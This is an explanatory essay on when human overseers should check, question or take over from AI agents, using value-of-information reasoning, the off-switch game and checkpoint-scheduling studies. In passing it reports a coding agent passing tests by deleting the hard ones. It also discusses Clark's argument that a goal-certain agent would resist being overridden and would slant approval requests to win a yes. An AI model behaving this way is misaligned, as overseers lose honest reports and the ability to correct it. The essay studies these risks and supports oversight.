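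A responder who takes over mid-task may also inherit the agent's mistakes and the damage it has done. In *SWE-Router*, the expensive model starts again from the original request, partly because a model that reads another's reasoning tends to pick up its mistakes. Starting again can also undo damage. If the programmer in case B had a snapshot of the project from before the run, she could restore the lost file. If this raised her chance of success to 80%, taking over would be worth 0.55, and she should do it rather than quit. No snapshot can reverse a trip agent's payment for flights. The helper's probability of failure therefore depends on what she can reverse as well as on how skilled she is.

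The stronger model can also take over for one step at a time. *R2V Agent* (2026) proposes this for small models that run into trouble partway through, for instance after a tool fails or a web page contains hidden malicious instructions. The stronger model handles the risky step, then the small one carries on. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) instead makes the switch permanent. Its method separately estimates whether the stronger agent would succeed at all and how much evidence of trouble should build up before the switch. The first estimate matters for prefixes like case B, where a handoff isn't worthwhile however strong the evidence that the agent is failing. In a simulation, the method's success rate was 7.4 to 11.1 percentage points higher than that of routers with similar cost that chose per task, per step or at a fixed point.

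### The price of a minute

A flat 0.05 for the helper's time is too simple for someone who supervises a dozen agents. She can't answer them all, and any time she spends on one is taken from the others.

Suppose that she has T minutes. Request i would take m_i minutes and has an expected gain of g_i. She wants to choose the requests with the largest total gain that fit into T minutes. The standard method is to put a price μ on each minute and accept a request if its gain covers its price:

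g_i > μ × m_i, or equivalently g_i / m_i > μ.

If μ, the value placed on each minute of her time, is too low, she will accept more requests than she has time for, and if it is too high, she will sit idle. The right value is the one at which the accepted requests just fill her time. It equals the lowest gain per minute among the requests she accepts, which is roughly what one more minute would be worth to her. The flat 0.05 still accounts separately for the interruption itself.

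She should therefore rank requests by gain per minute. If case A takes four minutes, it yields 1.39/4, or about 0.35 a minute. Case C takes one minute and yields 0.45, so it comes first, though its total gain is only a third as large. If there are enough requests like case C to fill her whole day, she should never get to case A, because four minutes spent on those requests would yield 1.80 instead of 1.39.

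Ranking by gain per minute can lead her to choose the wrong requests when she can't leave one half done. Suppose she has four minutes left and only cases A and C are waiting. If she follows the ranking, she starts with C, which leaves three minutes. That isn't enough for A, so she gains 0.45 instead of the 1.39 she would have gained from A. The loss is never more than the gain of the first request that doesn't fit, so it matters little over a long day of short requests.

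A more serious mistake is to credit her with gains that don't require her. Her time should be allocated by how much she adds over the best option that doesn't involve her. In case A, a controller could stop the agent without asking anyone, which is worth zero. Four minutes of her time raise that to 0.75, a gain of about 0.19 a minute rather than 0.35. If the stronger model is also available, she adds 0.36 in case A, or 0.09 a minute, and 0.06 in case C, or 0.06 a minute, which reverses their order.

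People who supervise robots have faced this problem for longer. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) studied a few operators in charge of many robots, any of which may fail at a task and get stuck. They used the Whittle index, which scores each robot by the penalty on helping that would make helping it and leaving it alone equally good. The operators help the robots with the highest scores. The index requires the robots' behavior to meet certain conditions, and in simulations that met them, this policy was close to optimal.

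Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) show in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that such a score doesn't always let a person judge each agent's request without looking at the others, which limits its appeal. In their model, each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search for it in old records or ask a person, who answers at most one question per period. Every unfinished task causes a certain loss per period, called its weight. If the agents have no other work to do and only the person can supply the answers, she should take the questions in order of weight. This is a case of Smith's rule, a 1956 result about scheduling jobs.

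The rule can fail when the agents might find the answers themselves. In one example, an urgent task has weight 4 and a 75% chance that a search will succeed, while another task has weight 1 and a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer the urgent one first, for an expected loss of 6.10 rather than 6.14. If there is also a third task, with weight 0.5 and no answer in the records, she should answer the task with weight 1 first, for an expected loss of 7.36 rather than 7.65. This is because the agent on the urgent task will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves her free for the third task. The first two tasks are the same in both cases, so no score based on each task alone could order them correctly both times.

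Wang and colleagues therefore calculate a penalty for each pair of tasks, which is the extra loss when the two share one person instead of having one each. If both tasks must wait for her, she is available in half of the periods, and the weights are 4 and 1, the task with weight 1 waits two extra periods on average, so the penalty is 2. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy that adds up these pairwise penalties came, on average, within 0.07% of the lowest possible loss. Its loss was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always right and that the system has the correct value of every probability in the model, so these figures measure only coordination.

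### Whose probabilities

The agent and the overseer may disagree about p. Suppose the trip agent in case C reports a 5% chance of failure and the programmer thinks it is 30%. By the agent's figure, continuing is worth 0.90 and a handoff 0.85, so she should leave it alone. By her own figure, continuing is worth 0.40, so she should step in. The two options are worth the same when the chance of failure is 7.5%. If both estimates had been above that, the disagreement would not have affected what she should do.

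Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, treat delegation as a decision by a *principal*, the person who might delegate, and use her probabilities and utilities throughout. She should still treat the agent's reports as evidence, and use its record to judge how much weight they deserve. For example, if one of Li and colleagues' overconfident agents reports a 77% chance of success halfway through a research question, she should put the chance much closer to the actual 31%.

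There is an exact condition for leaving every decision to the agent. The principal *totally trusts* it if

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. E is the agent's expectation and E_π is hers. In words, whenever she learns that the agent expects at least t, she expects at least t too. If the two share the same values, she does at least as well by delegating as by choosing herself in every possible decision problem if and only if she totally trusts the agent. The overconfident agents just described fail this test badly.

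Herrmann and colleagues show that once values can differ, delegating *every* kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating a particular decision requires much less, but misalignment still makes it less valuable. In one of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it and take what is inside. Opening is worth 2 on average, so she would open it. Bob could decide for her, and he sees one of the values that is *not* in the box. If he wanted exactly what she wants, he would open it unless he saw the 8, and letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to her. But Bob's payoff from opening is hers plus 4 or hers minus 3, with equal probability. If it is hers plus 4, he always opens the box, and if it is hers minus 3, he opens it only if he has seen the −5. Letting him decide is then worth about 1.92 to Alice, less than the 2 she expects from opening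 the box herself, so she should decide for herself even though he knows more.

An overseer who leaves an agent alone delegates all its remaining choices to it. To calculate Q_continue(h), she has to predict what the agent will do given its aims and beliefs, and then value the results by her own. If a coding agent makes the tests pass by deleting the difficult ones, it has succeeded by one standard, and she should count it under p.

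### When the goal is uncertain

The overseer may also be unsure what the user wants, especially if she is a colleague rather than the user, or a program. The expected-utility answer is to average over the possible goals, weighting each by its probability:

Q_a(h) = Σ_g P(g) × Q_a(h | g).

Suppose the trip agent is about to buy a non-refundable ticket and the overseer could switch the booking to a refundable one. There is a 90% chance that the traveller's dates are firm, in which case the higher fare reduces utility by 0.05. There is a 10% chance that her plans will change, in which case the refund increases utility by 1. The expected gain from switching is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.055, so the overseer should switch, even though doing so will probably prove unnecessary.

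This only works if the utilities under different goals are on the same scale. If the refund were worth 0.4 instead of 1, the gain would be −0.005, and the ticket should stay as it is. For a single traveller, a reasonable way to set the scale is to ask what she would pay for each outcome. If the goals belong to different people, the overseer also has to decide how much each person's loss counts.

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues) avoids both the probabilities and the scale. The roles are reversed in this system, where a person steers and an AI copilot can replace her action with its own. For each possible goal, the copilot's action scores +1 if it is better than the person's and −1 if it is worse. The copilot intervenes only if the average score is exactly +1, which means its action is better for every goal she might have.

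They tested this on a simulated spacecraft that has to land at a spot known only to the pilot. Tipping over is bad wherever she wants to land, so the copilot can prevent it without knowing her destination. Eight human pilots controlled the craft better with the copilot than without it. In a simulated robot arm task, the score of a pilot whose actions were often random rose from 1.6 to 3.3 with help, while an expert's stayed at 18.8.

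Under the rule, an overseer would leave the trip agent's ticket alone, because the refundable fare is slightly worse if the dates are firm. A loss of 0.05 under one goal can block a gain of 1 under another, and the more goals she considers, the less often she will intervene. McMahan and colleagues accept this because they want to preserve the autonomy of the pilot, a human who stays in control when the copilot holds back. That reason doesn't apply to a person overseeing an AI agent, because holding back leaves the agent in control. She is better off using the probability-weighted average across goals, even if her probabilities are rough.

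## Asking when the answer is worth its cost

The traveller can say in a few seconds whether her dates are firm. Whether the agent should interrupt her to ask depends on what it would do with the answer.

### Howard's formula

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984) gave the standard account of what information is worth. Claude Shannon's information theory measures how informative a message is from probabilities alone. By that measure, news that you have lost everything on the stock market is as informative as news that you are having whale steak for supper, if the two are equally likely. Howard argued that a decision-maker also has to consider the consequences.

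If U_a is the utility of taking action a, the value of an answer is

E[max_a E(U_a | answer)] − max_a E(U_a).

Asking is worthwhile if the expected gain from choosing an action after hearing the answer, rather than without asking, is larger than the utility lost by asking. The expected utility without asking is that of the best action given what is already known. With asking, each possible answer has its own best action, and the expected utility is the average of the utilities expected from those actions, weighted by the probability of each answer.

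If the same action is best whatever the answer, the two terms are equal and the answer is worth nothing. Suppose the traveller has to take a certain flight and only one seat is left. The agent gains nothing by asking whether she prefers an aisle seat, even if it has no idea what she would say.

A free answer can't have negative value either, because whoever receives it can ignore it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect. *The Value of Knowledge* points out that the theorem assumes gathering the information doesn't change the situation or the available actions. An AI agent booking a trip may lose the last room while it waits an hour for a reply, and that loss should be counted against asking.

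Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. It doesn't know what the work will cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost from a clairvoyant would raise the expected profit by only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, but the company can do much more with it because it can bid just below the rival, or stay out if the price is too low.

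Since no real source is better than a clairvoyant, these figures are also the most the company should pay anyone for the information. Howard concludes that it shouldn't hire cost accountants unless they charge well under 1/96.

Knowing both numbers is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. The difference can be much larger. Suppose two people are flying in separately, each equally likely to land on Saturday or Sunday, and a shared taxi is worth +1 if they land on the same day and −1 if they don't. Learning both dates is worth 0.5. Learning only one leaves the chance of a match at one half, so that answer is worth nothing by itself, and an agent that evaluated its questions one at a time would never ask the first one.

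### An approval request

Suppose that a coding agent wants to delete a folder of what look like old build files, so that it has room to run the tests. There is an 80% chance that nobody needs the folder, in which case deleting it is worth +1. There is a 20% chance that it holds someone's only copy of her results, in which case deleting it is worth −3. Leaving the folder alone ends the task and is worth zero. Deleting without asking is therefore worth

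0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2.

If the agent asks a user who knows what is in the folder, it deletes when she says yes and stops when she says no. The expected utility is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so her answer adds 0.6. If interrupting her reduces utility by 0.05, as a handoff did in the earlier examples, the agent clearly should ask.

The value of the answer depends on how sure the agent already is. Let s be the probability that the deletion is safe. Deleting without asking is worth s − 3(1 − s) = 4s − 3, which is positive only if s is above 0.75. With a perfect answer, the decision is worth s. The value of the answer is therefore s when s is below 0.75 and 3(1 − s) when it is above. It is highest at 0.75, where deleting the folder and leaving it are worth the same.

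If asking reduces utility by 0.05, the agent should ask when s is between 0.05 and about 0.983. It should delete the folder without asking when s is above that range, and leave the folder alone without asking when s is below it. If the agent instead asked whenever failure looked likely enough, it would act correctly at the upper end of the range, but at the lower end it would interrupt the user about a deletion she would almost certainly refuse.

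### When the person is sometimes wrong

Now suppose that the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not the folder is safe to delete. She approves a safe deletion with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e, so following her answer is worth

0.8(1 − e) − 0.2 × 3e = 0.8 − 1.4e.

If she is wrong 10% of the time, following her answer has an expected utility of 0.66. Deleting without asking has an expected utility of 0.2, so her answer is worth 0.46. If she is wrong 3/7 of the time, or about 43%, following her answer also has an expected utility of 0.2, so her answer is worth nothing.

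It hasn't lost all its information, though. If she is wrong 45% of the time and says no, the probability that the deletion is safe falls from 0.80 to about 0.77. The agent has learned something, but 0.77 is still above 0.75, so it would delete the folder anyway. (Above an error rate of 4/7, the value returns, because she is wrong so often that the agent would do well to do the opposite of what she says.)

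The two kinds of mistake cost different amounts, so the user's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to what her answers are worth. Here are three users who differ in how often they refuse a safe deletion and approve a harmful one:

| User | Refuses a safe deletion | Approves a harmful one | Accuracy | Worth of following her | Value of her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 0% | 84% | 0.64 | 0.44 |
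| Lenient | 0% | 80% | 84% | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |

The user who approves every request is right 80% of the time, because 80% of them are safe. The agent would be right just as often if it didn't ask her, and asking lowers utility by 0.05.

### Information and skill

Asking is an intervention like any other, so it has an expected gain. This gain has two parts:

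(value of the answer − cost of asking) + (best Q without asking − Q_continue).

If letting the agent continue is the best choice without an answer, the second part is zero. The expected gain is then the value of the information minus its cost, so the two criteria agree. In the deletion example, both give 0.55 for a user who is always right.

The expected gain from asking exceeds the value of the information when continuing is a bad bet. Suppose the deletion is only 60% likely to be safe and the agent will go ahead unless someone intervenes. Continuing is worth −0.6 and asking is worth 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, for an expected gain of 1.15. But the overseer could have gained 0.6 of that by stopping the agent without asking, so the information accounts for only 0.55.

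They also part when the person contributes skill. Suppose that the trip agent has to choose between two flights and doesn't know which one the traveller wants. It can book either without difficulty, but the wrong one is a failure. Meanwhile, a coding agent knows which repair is needed but botches the edits half the time, and a programmer could do them perfectly. Under the usual payoffs, with a cost of 0.05 for either a question or a handoff:

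| Task | Continue | Ask | Hand off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip: the agent doesn't know the traveller's preference | 0 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Code: the agent can't do the edits reliably | 0 | −0.05 | 0.95 |

The handoff in the first row goes to a colleague who doesn't know what the traveller wants either. Both agents have a failure score of 0.5, and in both cases the best intervention gains 0.95. All of the gain in the traveller's case comes from information. No answer the programmer could give would help the second agent, so a system that considered only questions would let that agent fail half the time.

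If the traveller booked her own flight and made a mistake 10% of the time, the handoff in the first row would be worth 0.75. She has the information, but the agent is better at booking, so it should still ask her and then book the flight itself.

### The off-switch game

The same inequality appears in an argument about why an agent might let people switch it off. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it intends and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

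If she stops the robot exactly when U is negative, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Acting at once is worth E[U] and switching itself off is worth zero, so the robot's incentive to wait is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is Howard's formula for the case of a perfect answer and a choice between acting and not acting. With the deletion payoffs, it again gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The robot has a reason to leave the switch working because whether she uses it is evidence of what she wants. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that U is positive.

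Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes, and found that the robot's incentive to wait then depends on how its uncertainty compares with the person's unreliability. Similarly, in the deletion example, an agent acting in the user's interests would prefer not to give her the choice if her error rate were above 3/7.

In 2017, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when a person's orders don't always match her preferences, a robot that tries to infer the preferences can do better than one that follows the orders literally. They also found that the inferring robot does worse if its model of the person is wrong, for instance because it leaves out something she cares about. They suggested that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience.

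The deletion example shows why erring in that direction makes sense. With the user who is wrong 45% of the time, if the deletion is 80% likely to be safe, as the agent estimates, obeying her is worth 0.17 and deleting regardless is worth 0.20, so disobeying gains 0.03. If the true figure is 60%, obeying her is worth −0.21 and deleting regardless is worth −0.60, so disobeying loses 0.39. An agent would have to be very sure of its estimate to risk losing 0.39 to gain 0.03. If the files are hers, she is also entitled to refuse even when she is wrong about them.

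### An agent that is certain of its goal

The argument for waiting assumes that the agent is trying to serve the person and is unsure how. Suppose instead that the coding agent's only goal is to finish the repair, which it values at +1, and that it is certain the deletion will help. Deleting is worth 1 to the agent, but asking is worth only 0.8, because a user with perfect judgment will refuse 20% of the time. Her ability to refuse therefore lowers the agent's expected utility by 0.2, even though it raises hers by 0.6.

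Clark (2026) makes the general version of this argument in *The Veto Variable*. If an agent treats its goal as settled, any chance that people will override it lowers how much of the goal it expects to achieve, almost regardless of what the goal is. Other things being equal, it would prefer that chance to be smaller. "Settled" is a strong condition, because the agent must be sure of its goal and also see no value in having people correct its mistakes in pursuing it. A coding agent that is certain it should fix a bug, but knows it sometimes deletes the wrong folder, still has a reason to ask.

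Giving the agent a benevolent goal doesn't remove the problem. Clark argues that an agent whose goal is human welfare would have no reason to get rid of the people who can override it, but could still try to make them less likely to use that power. For example, an agent asking for approval might describe a deletion in whatever terms are most likely to get a yes. The user's answer would then be less valuable, because she would approve more of the harmful deletions.

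These are claims about incentives. Clark acknowledges that the size of the incentive is an open question and that people disagree about how many real systems hold their goals this way. An agent that is uncertain about its goal has the opposite incentive and prefers to defer, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and the person's judgment is good enough.

### How recent agents price a check

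To use Howard's formula, an agent needs probabilities for the possible answers, a value for each action under each answer, and the cost of asking. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) focuses on the probabilities. Its agents weigh the cost of document searches and code tests, not of a person's time, but the decision has the same form.

In their question-answering task, the agent can answer from memory or search for a document first. A search multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If p_da is the chance of a correct direct answer and p_ret the chance after a search, the agent should search when

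p_ret × γ ≥ p_da.

Qwen3-8B, the model tested, answered correctly 22.6% of the time from memory and 57.8% after a search. For a question with those chances, searching is worthwhile if γ is above about 0.39. The right choice varies between questions because the model can answer some from memory but not others.

The method estimates p_da before the agent decides whether to search. The model outputs a confidence score, a correction fitted on other questions converts it into a realistic probability, and the result goes into the prompt. The correction reduced the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. The average reward was 0.213 for always searching, 0.226 for never searching, 0.283 when the model chose whether to search, and 0.293 when it also had the corrected probability.

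The improvement was much larger in a puzzle where the model had to find a prize in one of three boxes and could accept a penalty to check a box before choosing. The model followed Ding and colleagues' reference strategy in 94% of cases when the prompt gave the probability for each box, and in 23% when it didn't. So the model could work out when to check once it had the probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach it to weigh penalties in a task that involved reading data files of unknown format. The trained agent always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, even when the penalty was large for tests and small for attempts. An agent trained with explicit probabilities for the file formats varied its behaviour with the penalties and earned a reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the agent trained without them.

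A multiplied cost has a drawback when mistakes do damage. Under this formula, a failed run scores zero no matter how many searches it made or how much harm it did, so the folder of irreplaceable results couldn't be scored as −3.

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGE-Agent, which calls software tools and can ask the user to clarify a request. A request such as "book me a flight" leaves some of the tool's settings blank. The agent lists candidate ways to fill them in and gives each a probability. It values a question by how much it expects the answer to raise the probability of the most likely candidate.

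Suppose the traveller hasn't said which of two airports or which of four dates she wants. There are eight possible bookings, each with probability 1/8. Asking about the date raises the best candidate's probability to 1/2, so that question is worth 3/8. Asking about the airport raises it only to 1/4, so that question is worth 1/8. The agent should ask about the date first. After that, asking about the airport raises the probability from 1/2 to 1.

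SAGE-Agent subtracts a penalty from this value for each time it has already asked about the same setting, so the first question about any setting carries no penalty, however busy the user is. It stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a tenth of the leading candidate's probability.

Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on requests for travel bookings, document editing and three other kinds of task, with a language model playing the user. On ambiguous requests with GPT-4o as the agent, 59.7% of the tool calls were fully correct, compared with 55.7% for the best alternative, and the average number of questions fell from 2.56 to 1.39. On requests that already contained all the necessary details, SAGE-Agent still asked an average of 1.08 questions, about half as many as the alternatives, although a question whose answer is already in the request should have no value.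 Because the simulated user had the intended task in its prompt, the test provides little evidence about users who misread a question or haven't made up their minds.

SAGE-Agent calculates a question's value using Howard's formula, with a payoff of 1 for the right tool call and 0 for any wrong one, so a wrong seat and a wrong non-refundable date count the same. Suppose an agent is 95% sure a deletion is safe. An answer would raise the chance of the right call by 0.05, which is less than a tenth of 0.95, so under SAGE-Agent's stopping rule the agent would go ahead without asking. If a harmful deletion counts as a loss of 3, the answer is worth 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, three times the loss from asking.

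*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses a measure closer to Shannon's, scoring questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. This measure also doesn't account for how much the answer matters. If the user is equally likely to want either option, asking which of two equally good hotels to book removes as much uncertainty as asking which of two dates to book, but only the question about dates can prevent a booking for the wrong day.

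Older work on ranking questions had the simpler task of finding the best one. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) scored each question about an online post by how useful the post would be with an answer added, averaged over the likely answers. Deciding whether to ask a question at all also requires knowing the value of not asking and how much the interruption would burden the person.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the agent estimates the value of asking and the value of acting, and does whichever has the higher value. The method penalizes long messages, and in the main experiments the penalty begins at 100 words for the agent's message and 50 for the user's reply. Length is a crude measure of effort, since a short question with a one-word reply incurs no penalty even if the user spends ten minutes finding the answer. Liu, Jiao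 and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents' Last Doubt* that a controller trained on the outcomes of alternative actions outperformed rules adapted from SAGE-Agent and Calibrate-Then-Act.

In much of this work, a language model supplies the probabilities. In *Value of Information* (2026), the model states how likely each possible user goal is, then predicts how a user with that goal would answer a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question. If the model is overconfident about the goal, it will undervalue the question that would have corrected it. For example, an agent that puts the chance that a deletion is safe at 99% when it is 80% will value a perfect answer at 0.03 instead of 0.6, and won't ask.

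The calculation also takes effort. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) proves that an agent should consult a critic, another model that reviews its work, only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost. Because the expected improvement is too hard to compute, the paper uses simpler signs of ambiguity in the agent's output instead.

James Matheson applied Howard's formula to this problem in a 1968 paper that also appears in Howard and Matheson's collection. He returned to the company bidding for a contract and put the amounts in millions of dollars. A complete analysis of the company's costs would raise its expected profit by $3,472 and cost $3,000, for a net gain of $472. A rough analysis based on three random samples would raise it by $2,270 and cost $1,450, for a larger net gain of $820. By the same reasoning, an overseer may do better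 with a fixed schedule of checkpoints than with a fresh calculation at every step, even if some of the checks prove unnecessary.

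## Fixing the checks in advance

An overseer can decide before a run starts when a person will look at the work. She might calculate a schedule, such as checks after steps 2 and 5. She might also list actions that always need approval, such as payments. Either way, nobody has to estimate anything while the agent is working. But a plan made in advance can't respond to what happens during the run. If the next check comes after step 5, the agent will carry on past an obvious error at step 3.

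### How people check an agent's work

To find out what a check involves, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks. For most tasks, participants looked at the work only at the end, which seven of the eight disliked.

Most of the users followed the same routine. The user *confirms* the result by comparing the final screenshot with what she expected. If something is wrong, she *diagnoses* the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until she finds the first mistake. In one booking, the agent's activity list read "click July 4th," but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. She then *corrects* the agent by telling it what to fix, and the agent *redoes* the work from that step onward. Checking earlier leaves fewer steps to search and redo.

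In 5 of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error. Two were hotel bookings, where it was unclear what counted as an error. For example, the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, which involved the cooking game Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong but missed the original mistake because they had expected the agent to correct it later.

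The model Zhou and colleagues built from this routine leaves out both problems. In the model, a user who checks a step always knows whether the work so far is correct, and an agent that has made a mistake never recovers unless she intervenes. The second assumption makes early checks look more valuable than they are for agents that often repair their own errors.

### The expected time until the next check

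Let p_m be the probability that the agent gets step m right, given that every earlier step is right. Suppose that the user has confirmed the work up to step i and will next check after step j. The probability that she finds no mistake is

P(i, j) = p_{i+1} × … × p_j,

and the probability that the first mistake is at step m is

F(m) = p_{i+1} × … × p_{m−1} × (1 − p_m).

T[i, j] is the expected time to finish the task correctly from step i if the next check comes after step j. V(i) is the smallest T[i, j] over all choices of j, or the expected time with the best schedule. Then

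T[i, j] = confirm_j + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ_m F(m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m−1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j.

The user always spends time confirming step j. If the work is right, the remaining time is V(j). If the first mistake was at step m, she inspects steps i + 1 to m and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. She now knows that everything before step m is right, so the remaining time is V(m−1). The agent's first pass through the steps isn't in the formula, because it takes the same time under every schedule.

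The time spent explaining corrections doesn't affect the best schedule either. The agent has to get each step right eventually, and each attempt at step m fails with probability 1 − p_m, so the average number of corrections at that step is (1 − p_m)/p_m, no matter where the checks are. Zhou and colleagues therefore drop this term when they calculate the schedule.

The corrected step has the same chance of failing as before. If an agent picks the wrong date 30% of the time, it still has a 30% chance of picking a wrong date after the user tells it which one to choose. An overseer who expects her explanation to help has to raise p_m herself.

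### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a five-step task, whose steps the agent gets right with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. The calculation starts at the end, where V(5) = 0 because nothing remains to be done.

If the user has confirmed step 4, the only possible next check is after step 5. It takes one unit. With probability 0.15, step 5 is wrong, so she spends one unit inspecting it, the agent spends one redoing it, and they are back where they started. Writing T for T[4, 5],

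T = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + T),

so 0.85 × T = 1.3 and T is about 1.53.

From step 3, the user can next check after step 4 or step 5. If she waits until step 5, the first mistake is at step 4 with probability 0.15 and at step 5 with probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Inspection and redoing take three units in total in either case, so

T = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + T) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53),

which gives about 2.39. Checking after step 4 first would give 2.96, so she should wait. Working backward in this way fills in the whole table:

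| Last confirmed step | Next check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | Best next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 7.69 | 7.51 | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 | 2 |
| 1 | | 5.50 | 5.48 | 5.77 | 5.94 | 3 |
| 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | 3.22 | 5 |
| 3 | | | | 2.96 | 2.39 | 5 |
| 4 | | | | | 1.53 | 5 |

(Zhou and colleagues give the same checks but seem to number the starting points from one.)

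If all goes well, the user checks after step 2 and again at the end. The first check comes right after the two least reliable steps, before the agent can build on a mistake in either. She needs the row for step 1 only if the first check shows that step 2 went wrong.

The expected time is 7.51 units, compared with 8.96 for checking every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end, even after corrections. The exact position of the first check matters less, since moving it one step earlier adds 0.18 units and moving it one step later adds 0.34.

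Zhou and colleagues varied an agent's success rate per step in a simulated 16-step image-editing task. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the rate was 70% or below, but only the check at the end when it was 99%. When they made four middle steps much less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around those steps.

This is an expected-utility calculation in which the only loss is time. A check, like a question, is worthwhile because the answer may change what happens next. But the probabilities are averages for each kind of step, so the schedule is the same whether the agent's first two steps looked careful or confused. Zhou and colleagues allow the overseer to update the probabilities as she sees more of the agent's work and recalculate the schedule for the remaining steps, though doing this more often leaves less of the schedule fixed in advance.

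### Testing the schedule with users

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. The agents were simulations with fixed speeds and prepared mistakes, so the researchers could compare the same error under two schedules. Each participant supervised shopping, image editing and Overcooked, once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end.

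The average time fell from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%. The reduction was 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for Overcooked and 7.46% for image editing. Users spent more time on confirmation in total, but each confirmation was 38% shorter because there were fewer steps to review. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%. The saving in redo time mattered most because the agent was working for most of a session.

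The benefit depended on where the mistake was. The calculated checks cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but they made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. When the mistake comes late, the earlier checks find nothing, and the check at the end would have caught it with little work to redo.

The average therefore depends on the mix of errors, which the experimenters chose. Both trials in each comparison contained a mistake. Under the success rates used to calculate the schedules, about a third of runs would have no mistakes, and the extra checks would only slow those runs down. But first mistakes tend to come early. In shopping, the assumed success rate was 87.5% for each of eight steps, which puts about 63% of first mistakes in the first four steps. The study doesn't show which effect would be larger in ordinary use.

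Zhou and colleagues also set the success rates for the experiment, using figures from their own earlier runs: 87.5% for shopping, 91% for image editing and 93% for Overcooked. These rates don't describe how reliable today's agents are, and a user with a better agent should check less often than the participants did.

Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the calculated checks and 7 preferred one check at the end. One of the 39 said the calculated checks balanced efficiency and reliability. But the participants never tried a check after every step, or a simple rule such as one check halfway through, so their preference doesn't show that the calculation chose better points than a rough guess would have.

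Zhou and colleagues addressed this with a simulation in which every step had the same chance of becoming a checkpoint. They varied that chance and ran each version 5,000 times. Their schedule was only slightly faster than the best random version, which had the same number of checks. When the steps are about equally reliable, most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right number of checks. The simulation used the same assumptions as the model, including that users never miss an error, so it can't show what happens when they do.

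Participants also misjudged some tasks. Many thought shopping was trivial and expected few checks, but the agent often failed at it. A schedule based on actual error rates can correct this, although the extra checks may annoy users who don't know the reason for them.

### When a mistake can't be undone

In the model, every mistake can be repaired by spending more time. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes can also lead to a flight-change fee, an email sent to the wrong person or a permanently deleted file. They suggest adding such losses to the calculation and requiring checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

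Adding the losses can change when a check should happen. Suppose step 5 in the example pays for a trip, and the user has confirmed the first two steps. The fastest schedule has no further check until after the payment, and its expected time is 3.22 units. Mistakes at steps 3 and 4 lead to an average of 0.29 payments for the wrong trip. A check after step 4 prevents these payments but raises the expected time to 3.65 units. The check is worthwhile if a wrong payment does more harm than a delay of about 1.5 units. If a unit is ten seconds, almost any wrong payment does more harm than the equivalent delay of 15 seconds.

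A check after step 4 doesn't catch a mistake in the payment itself, such as an extra insurance policy. To catch that, the agent has to show the user exactly what it is about to buy and wait for her approval. Unlike a checkpoint, which reviews work the agent has already done, an approval request lets a person stop an action before it happens.

### What mandatory approval covers

Researchers, governments and AI companies broadly agree that agents should stop for approval before some actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents notes that people can't approve every action in a long task and instead recommends "structured human decisions at defined intervention points," chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

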